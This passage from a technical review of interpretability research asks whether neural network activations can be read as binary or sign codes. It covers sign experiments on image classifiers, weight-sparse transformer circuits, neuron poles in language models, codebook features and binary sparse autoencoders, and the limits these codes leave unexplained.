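The assumption that residuals cancel is also less reliable in the widest layers. The average correlation between units' residuals was at most 0.10 in layers up to 256 units wide, but rose as high as 0.6 at widths of 512 or more. Göring and colleagues explain that most units in these wider layers are almost always on or almost always off. The sign of such a unit contains almost no information about the image, so anything the unit contributes must come from its magnitude.

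### Training images of a class to have different signs

Another experiment tested whether networks must give images of the same class similar sign codes to classify new images. To measure similarity, Göring and colleagues found the five training images with sign codes closest to a given image's and recorded the share with the same label as that image. Across networks of different sizes, the rank correlation between this share and test accuracy was 0.83.

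They then added a penalty during training whenever two images of the same class switched on the same hidden units. A SiLU network with eight layers of 1,024 units still reached 97% accuracy on the training images, but its test accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with about 83% for an ordinary network of the same size. The penalty had similar effects on ReLU and GELU networks, but weaker effects on tanh networks.

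The penalized network memorized its training images but learned little that applied to new ones. But the penalty changes more than signs, because it pushes images of the same class to use separate sets of units throughout the network, so they can't share features, whether binary or graded. To show that signs in particular matter, one would need a comparison network trained to give images of a class similar signs but different magnitudes. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may affect other properties of the network.

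All this evidence comes from small image classifiers, and the two interventions covered only feedforward and residual networks. The sign code also leaves out the attention weights of vision transformers, which are continuous and never negative. Göring and colleagues leave language models to future work. Zhou and colleagues found sign changes in 2-bit language models, but these don't show how much of a language model's computation lies in its signs, because rounding also changed the magnitudes.

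### On-off units and graded units in sparse transformers

Some language models are simple enough that we can check whether individual units work as switches. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with all other units fixed at their average activations.

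The search learns a number for each unit, and a step function turns it into "keep" or "remove". Training uses a surrogate gradient for the step, as in a BNN. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary transformers with a similar ability to predict text.

A stricter test is to replace a unit's activation with a step function, so that the unit outputs one value when its activation is below a chosen threshold and another when it is above. If the model performs as well as before, only whether the unit is on or off matters. Gao and colleagues report that some features in their models can't be made binary because the features' magnitudes carry further information.

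One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. A neuron in the first layer detects that a string has opened. Another is positive if the opening mark is double and negative if it is single. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which sets the closing mark. The second neuron's sign matters most for this choice, so a step function at zero would keep the necessary information.

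The other circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and writes the result to a channel whose magnitude represents nesting depth. A second head compares this magnitude with a threshold and becomes active only inside nested lists. A step at zero in the channel would lose the difference between one level and two. A step at a higher value could preserve it, but the right value depends on the length of the text. One open bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, and two give 0.2. But two in twenty also give 0.1, so a long nested list can produce the same average as a short flat one.

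Gao and colleagues predicted from this circuit that long nested lists would fool the model. These lists did fool the full model, and they also fooled ordinary transformers of similar ability. The researchers also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. Recording only whether the depth channel was on would not have revealed the reason for either error.

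These models are a poor substitute for large language models because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Even their simplest circuits took about a day each to interpret by hand.

### Different meanings for positive and negative activations

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses signs in another way, in larger language models. It describes how a feed-forward neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the model's hidden state. An activation of +2 adds 2w, and an activation of −2 adds −2w. These push the model's output in opposite directions, so the two signs can have different meanings. Someone who describes the neuron without separating them may wrongly conclude that it mixes unrelated concepts.

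In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate "poles". Preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to text about the *Titanic* and weakly to text about other voyages or steam engines. Its activation has the same sign in both cases, so keeping only the sign would lose the distinction.

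*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This leaves open whether a neuron adds different concepts on different occasions. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, when its activation is negative, promotes the word "John" in contexts as different as the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

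Neurons in Llama and Qwen models pass one weighted sum, the gate, through SiLU and multiply the result by a second weighted sum. The product is positive when both sums have the same sign, so its sign doesn't indicate whether the gate is open and isn't equivalent to the on-off pattern of a ReLU unit. The "John" neuron's negative activations occur when the gate is open and the other sum is negative.

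An activation's strength matters as well as its sign. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their usual values. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts chosen for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%, so the signs of those activations evidently mattered little. This is compatible with the finding that flipping 20% of signs disabled the image classifiers, because zeroing a weak activation barely changes it, while a random flip can reverse a strong one.

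This suggests that a three-valued code for each neuron (strongly positive, strongly negative or close to zero) would describe these models better than a sign code. But the experiment doesn't show that three values are enough, because the strongest 7.8% of activations kept their exact values. Tigges and colleagues also had language models write descriptions of neurons. A judge model used these to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text. Predicting how strongly it would fire on each token was harder. Substituting the predicted strengths for a disabled neuron's activations repaired 73% of the recoverable damage, and only for strong activations.

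The share of neurons that matter also varies between models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning for each sign, explaining one prediction by a large model may still require a great many neurons.

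These neurons are still continuous. Treating positive and negative activations separately makes a neuron easier to describe, but the exact strength of an activation may still affect what the model does. One could test this by replacing every strong activation with that neuron's average for the same sign and letting all later layers recompute their values. If the model's predictions barely changed, a short list of active neurons and their signs would describe its hidden state almost faithfully; otherwise, the description would also need the strengths.

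## Reading continuous models through learned binary codes

Researchers can also leave a model continuous and train a separate network to encode its activations as bits. Each bit then stands for a learned feature instead of a single neuron.

### The trouble with a feature's strength

The best-known tool of this kind is the sparse autoencoder, which Duan used to track features under quantization. A common version, the TopK autoencoder, rewrites an activation vector x as follows:

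z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)  
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder computes a score for each of thousands of features, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining feature's fixed vector by its score and adds the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Training minimizes the difference between x̂ and x. Researchers then label each feature according to the text that activates it.

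A label usually describes when a feature is active, but not how strongly. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature from the small language model SmolLM2-135M that fires inside Python documentation strings in the top 70% of its activation range. In the bottom 30%, it also fires in many kinds of text unrelated to code, so the obvious label is wrong for weak activations. Even when a label is right, later layers may use the feature's exact strength. Gao and colleagues, who trained the weight-sparse transformers of the previous section, argue that anyone fully explaining a feature must either account for its strength or claim that the strength doesn't matter. Binary features remove this requirement because they can only be on or off.

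### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, put the discrete description inside the model. A codebook is a list of learned vectors called codes, typically 10,000 of them. For each token, it processes a layer's output a in three steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between a and every code.
2. Select the k most similar codes.
3. Replace a with the sum of those codes.

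Later layers receive only this sum. A choice of 8 codes from 10,000 can carry at most 91 bits, compared with 16,384 bits for a vector of 1,024 numbers at 16-bit precision.

Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to trained transformers, then trained each model further to predict the next token and to keep each activation close to its codebook replacement. Selecting codes has no useful gradient, so they used the straight-through estimator.

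The first test was an artificial task in which a sequence moves between 100 numbered states, each leading to ten others. The original transformer made valid moves 96.8% of the time. With one code per codebook (k = 1), this fell to 96.4% when only the attention heads had codebooks, and to 63.7% when the feed-forward layers had them too. Raising k to 128 restored it to 95.8%. The clearest results come from a detailed analysis of the 63.7% version, the least accurate of these models.

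In that model, codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons at the same recall. Swapping the feed-forward codes for those of another state shifted the predictions most of the way to those that fit that state. Swapping codes in only one layer had a much smaller effect, because several layers held the same information.

They then fine-tuned a language model with 410 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. It predicted 50.5% of tokens correctly without codebooks and 46.7% with eight codes per attention head. The second figure is about the same as that of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. To steer the model, they found codes that were active throughout passages on one topic and switched them on at every token. The table shows how often the generated text mentioned the topic.

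| Topic | No intervention | One code replaced per codebook | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

A simple word search decided whether a text counted, so the figures don't measure how well the model wrote.

The method depends on changing the model. When Tamkin and colleagues trained only the codebooks and froze everything else, the Wikipedia model's accuracy dropped from about 46% to 31%. They acknowledge that the codes explain a new network rather than the original. Later work learns codes from a model's activations without inserting them into the model. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) freezes the language model and assigns each token's hidden state to the nearest code. *TRACE* (2026) trains codes to reconstruct a later layer from an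 earlier one, and uses them to detect and edit activations for safer text generation.

### Restricting features to on or off

Quirke and colleagues also left the model unchanged. They added one step to the TopK autoencoder:

x̂ = W_dec Binarise[TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)] + b_dec

Binarise turns every positive score into 1, so each feature adds either its whole vector or nothing. Training uses the slope of the sigmoid in place of the missing gradient.

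Most of their experiments used skip-transcoders, which predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input x. Skip-transcoders also add a continuous term, W_skip x, to the prediction. This term improves the predictions but bypasses the bits, like the real-valued shortcuts in many BNNs, so even the binary version is not fully discrete.

To score a feature, they had the language model Llama 3.1 describe it from 40 passages and then use the description to classify 100 more, half of which activated the feature. The model judged whole passages in the "detection" task and highlighted tokens in the "fuzzing" task. The F1 score penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

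On SmolLM2-135M, binary features matched or beat continuous ones on fuzzing when every feature counted equally. They often did worse when features counted in proportion to how often they fired. A larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, gave a better result for binary features:

| F1 score on SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, features count equally | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, features count equally | 0.839 | 0.670 |
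| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

This was a single training run, while the results on the smaller model are averages of three. It is unclear whether the frequency problem persists in larger models.

The problem comes from features that fire very often. In one layer of the smaller model, the most frequent binary feature fired on more than half of all tokens, with no pattern that anyone could identify. No continuous feature fired on more than 10% of tokens. Quirke and colleagues suspect, but say they can't prove, that information once held in weak activations had moved into these frequent features. If so, binarization only moves the uninterpretable part elsewhere.

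Replacing the real layer's output with a binary transcoder's also raised the model's prediction loss more than replacing it with a continuous transcoder's. As inputs to simple classifiers that detect a given concept, however, binary transcoders beat continuous ones at three of the four layers tested. At layer 9, for example, they scored 66.9, compared with 60.3 for the continuous ones.

Quirke and colleagues tested which binary features mattered by sorting them by interpretability score, dividing them into groups that fired about equally often, and switching off one group at a time. Nearly all the groups affected the loss by a similar amount, except for two groups with very high scores, which affected it more. Someone who studied only the interpretable features would therefore miss much of what the transcoder contributes.

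The scores can also be too high. One feature with perfect scores had the description "the verb 'search' or its variants", but it stayed off for some occurrences of those words. This didn't affect the scores because the test's non-activating passages were chosen at random and seldom contained a similar word. Quirke and colleagues don't recommend binary coders for most purposes. They suggest mixing binary and continuous features, since only some concepts are graded.

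### A binary autoencoder with an entropy penalty

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, tackle frequent features directly. Their autoencoder has one layer of two-valued units, written 0 and 1:

h = step(x W_in)  
x̂ = h W_out + b

It penalizes bits that are on too often across a batch of 512 activations, but sets no fixed limit on how many can be on. If bit i is on for a share pᵢ of the batch, the penalty is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A bit that is on 1% of the time adds 0.07, and one that is on 30% of the time adds 0.52. The usual formula for a bit's entropy also has a matching term for the time the bit is off, which the paper's formula omits. A second penalty applies when bits vary together.

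Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a few tokens that strongly activate a feature, had it describe what they have in common, and then had it judge whether the description fits other such tokens. Bits are only on or off, so in place of activation strength they used a measure of how unusual the bit's value is. For a bit that is nearly always off, this measure is highest when the bit is on. Unlike the F1 test, this test includes no tokens on which the feature is inactive, so a vague description can score well, although the instructions forbid very general ones.

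The table compares the binary autoencoder with two continuous ones on Llama 3.2-1B. The ReLU version has no fixed k and penalizes the total strength of its features. "Usable" features are those with a score above zero.

| Layer | Error, ReLU | Error, TopK | Error, binary | Usable features, TopK | Usable features, binary | Mean score, TopK | Mean score, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 2,763 | 2,449 | 0.445 | 0.439 |
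| 9 | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 2,542 | 3,624 | 0.461 | 0.394 |
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 2,684 | 4,140 | 0.452 | 0.382 |
| 14 | 0.00003 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 2,004 | 3,971 | 0.418 | 0.323 |

Cho and colleagues report no significant difference in reconstruction. That is roughly true compared with TopK, but the ReLU autoencoder's error at layer 14 is more than 1,000 times smaller.

They also argue that their features score best once the weak ones are removed, because the best 3,500 at layer 11 average 0.574. However, they didn't remove weak features from the other methods. TopK's 2,684 features that score above zero average about 0.575. The binary autoencoder's advantage in the deeper layers is that it finds more usable features.

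None of their experiments flips a single bit, but a steering test on film reviews comes closest. They averaged each bit over 512 prompts with eight solved examples and over 512 prompts with none, then kept the 256 largest differences between the averages. They decoded these differences into a vector and added it to the model's hidden state on prompts without examples. This raised accuracy more than vectors from the continuous autoencoders did. But both the averages and the strength of the added vector are continuous, so the test shows that the learned vectors are useful without showing that flipping individual bits would control the model's behavior.

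### Spreading a graded quantity over several bits

Some quantities in a model take more than two values, such as the nesting depth in the bracket circuit of the previous section. Gao and colleagues also found nodes whose values grew steadily through the text, which let the model attend more to recent tokens. Even so, when they replaced the units in their small circuits with step functions, the circuits could still do many of the tasks, especially in larger models.

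Suppose a model stores a nesting depth of 0, 1, 2 or 3 as 0, v, 2v or 3v, where v is a fixed vector. A continuous autoencoder needs one feature with four strengths. A binary code has to use several bits, and it can do so in different ways:

| Depth | "At least 1", "at least 2", "at least 3" | "Odd", "2 or more" | "Exactly 1", "exactly 2", "exactly 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
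| 1 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 0 | 0 1 | 0 1 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 | 0 0 1 |
| Vectors added | v, v, v | v, 2v | v, 2v, 3v |

All three codes reproduce the activation exactly. The middle one is the shortest but the hardest to read, because its first bit is on at depths 1 and 3 and off at 0 and 2.

The training objective determines which code is learned. If the four depths are equally common, the entropy penalty of Cho and colleagues is 1.31 for the first code, 1.00 for the second and 1.50 for the third. The second code is also the only one whose bits vary independently, so both of their penalties favor it, even though it is the least readable. A limit on the number of active features favors the third code, which never has more than one bit on.

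Flipping a bit also has different effects in different codes. At depth 3, switching off "at least 2" in the first code leaves "at least 3" on, a combination that no depth produces. Yet the decoded activation is 2v, which is normal for the model.

If the strength can take values in between, such as 1.4v, each code has to round. Halving the rounding error takes about twice as many bits in the first and third codes, but only one more bit in the second. Cho and colleagues offer an extension that works like the second code, reading a group of bits as one binary number before decoding. With groups of four, the error at layer 11 fell from 0.011 to 0.0066, and the number of active features fell from 5,464 to 2,841. Each group is then a feature with 16 possible strengths, which again need explaining.

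Since different codes can reconstruct an activation equally well, a good reconstruction doesn't show that the model itself uses the distinctions in the code. Iacus and Qi (2026) found a similar ambiguity in *ISBC*, where they compressed text embeddings (vectors that summarize whole documents) into 16 bits with about six switched on. Across 127,600 news items, 12,174 of the 65,536 possible combinations appeared, and 422 of these covered half the items. Individual bits and groups of bits corresponded to recognizable content, and some of these associations held for new documents. But the complete combinations depended partly on how training was randomly initialized, so Iacus and Qi don't treat them as a unique classification. Their method also describes documents rather than the steps by which a model processes them.

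### What the code leaves out

The main objection to all these methods is that the code describes only part of the activation. The model's later layers receive x, which equals the reconstruction x̂ plus a remainder r. Checking every combination of bits, or using a solver, can prove that the later layers never produce a certain output from x̂. But the proof holds only for a model that receives x̂, and the real model could still produce that output because of r. The code is especially likely to miss rare behaviors because they contribute almost nothing to the average error that training reduces.

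The part of an activation that its binary code fails to reconstruct can be large. Cho and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between activations and their binary reconstructions on text from a different source than the training data. With the default penalties, the similarity ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 across layers. At 0.80, the component of the activation perpendicular to the reconstruction is 60% as long as the activation.

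Codebook features avoid this problem within the altered network, because later layers receive only the codes. But the altered network is less accurate than the original and may compute its answers differently.

A small remainder doesn't make a code faithful either. A few huge activations can account for most of the variance, so an autoencoder can explain nearly all of it while missing much of what is in the other activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines this problem. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six continuous autoencoders for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. Across three tasks, their reconstruction error barely correlated (−0.11 to 0.03) with two measures of how badly the features' separate effects predicted their combined effect on the output.

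One reply is to leave the remainder r in place during interventions. To flip a feature, an experimenter can add its vector to x or subtract it, then run the rest of the real model. Because the features are binary, the size of the change is fixed and the experimenter doesn't have to choose it. The result holds for the actual model on that input, but it doesn't show what r contributes, and the altered activation may be one that no input produces.

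Another reply is that the model can do without some of the remainder. *ScopeSAE* (2026) trained a continuous autoencoder whose reconstructions gave the language model a lower prediction loss than the original activations. The improvement came from removing the part of the remainder orthogonal to the directions the paper identifies as relevant to prediction. Restoring the part along those directions lowered the loss by a further 0.111, so the autoencoder had also discarded some useful information. However, a lower loss doesn't make the reconstruction faithful, because an explanation based on x̂ can't account for mistakes that the model makes with x but not with x̂.

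Researchers can also reduce what autoencoders leave unexplained by training them on a narrower domain. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-9b on clinical text alone. On such text, these autoencoders left less unexplained than general-purpose ones did, and a linear formula could predict less of what was left. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that researchers use "dark matter" for several different measures of what autoencoders miss, so their percentages aren't interchangeable.

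An exact claim about the original model would need a proven limit on r for every allowed input, not just an average over a dataset. A verifier for continuous networks could then check the later layers for every remainder within that limit. If the remainder can be more than half as long as the activation, the check would probably fail, because a region that large is likely to contain activations that lead to different outputs.
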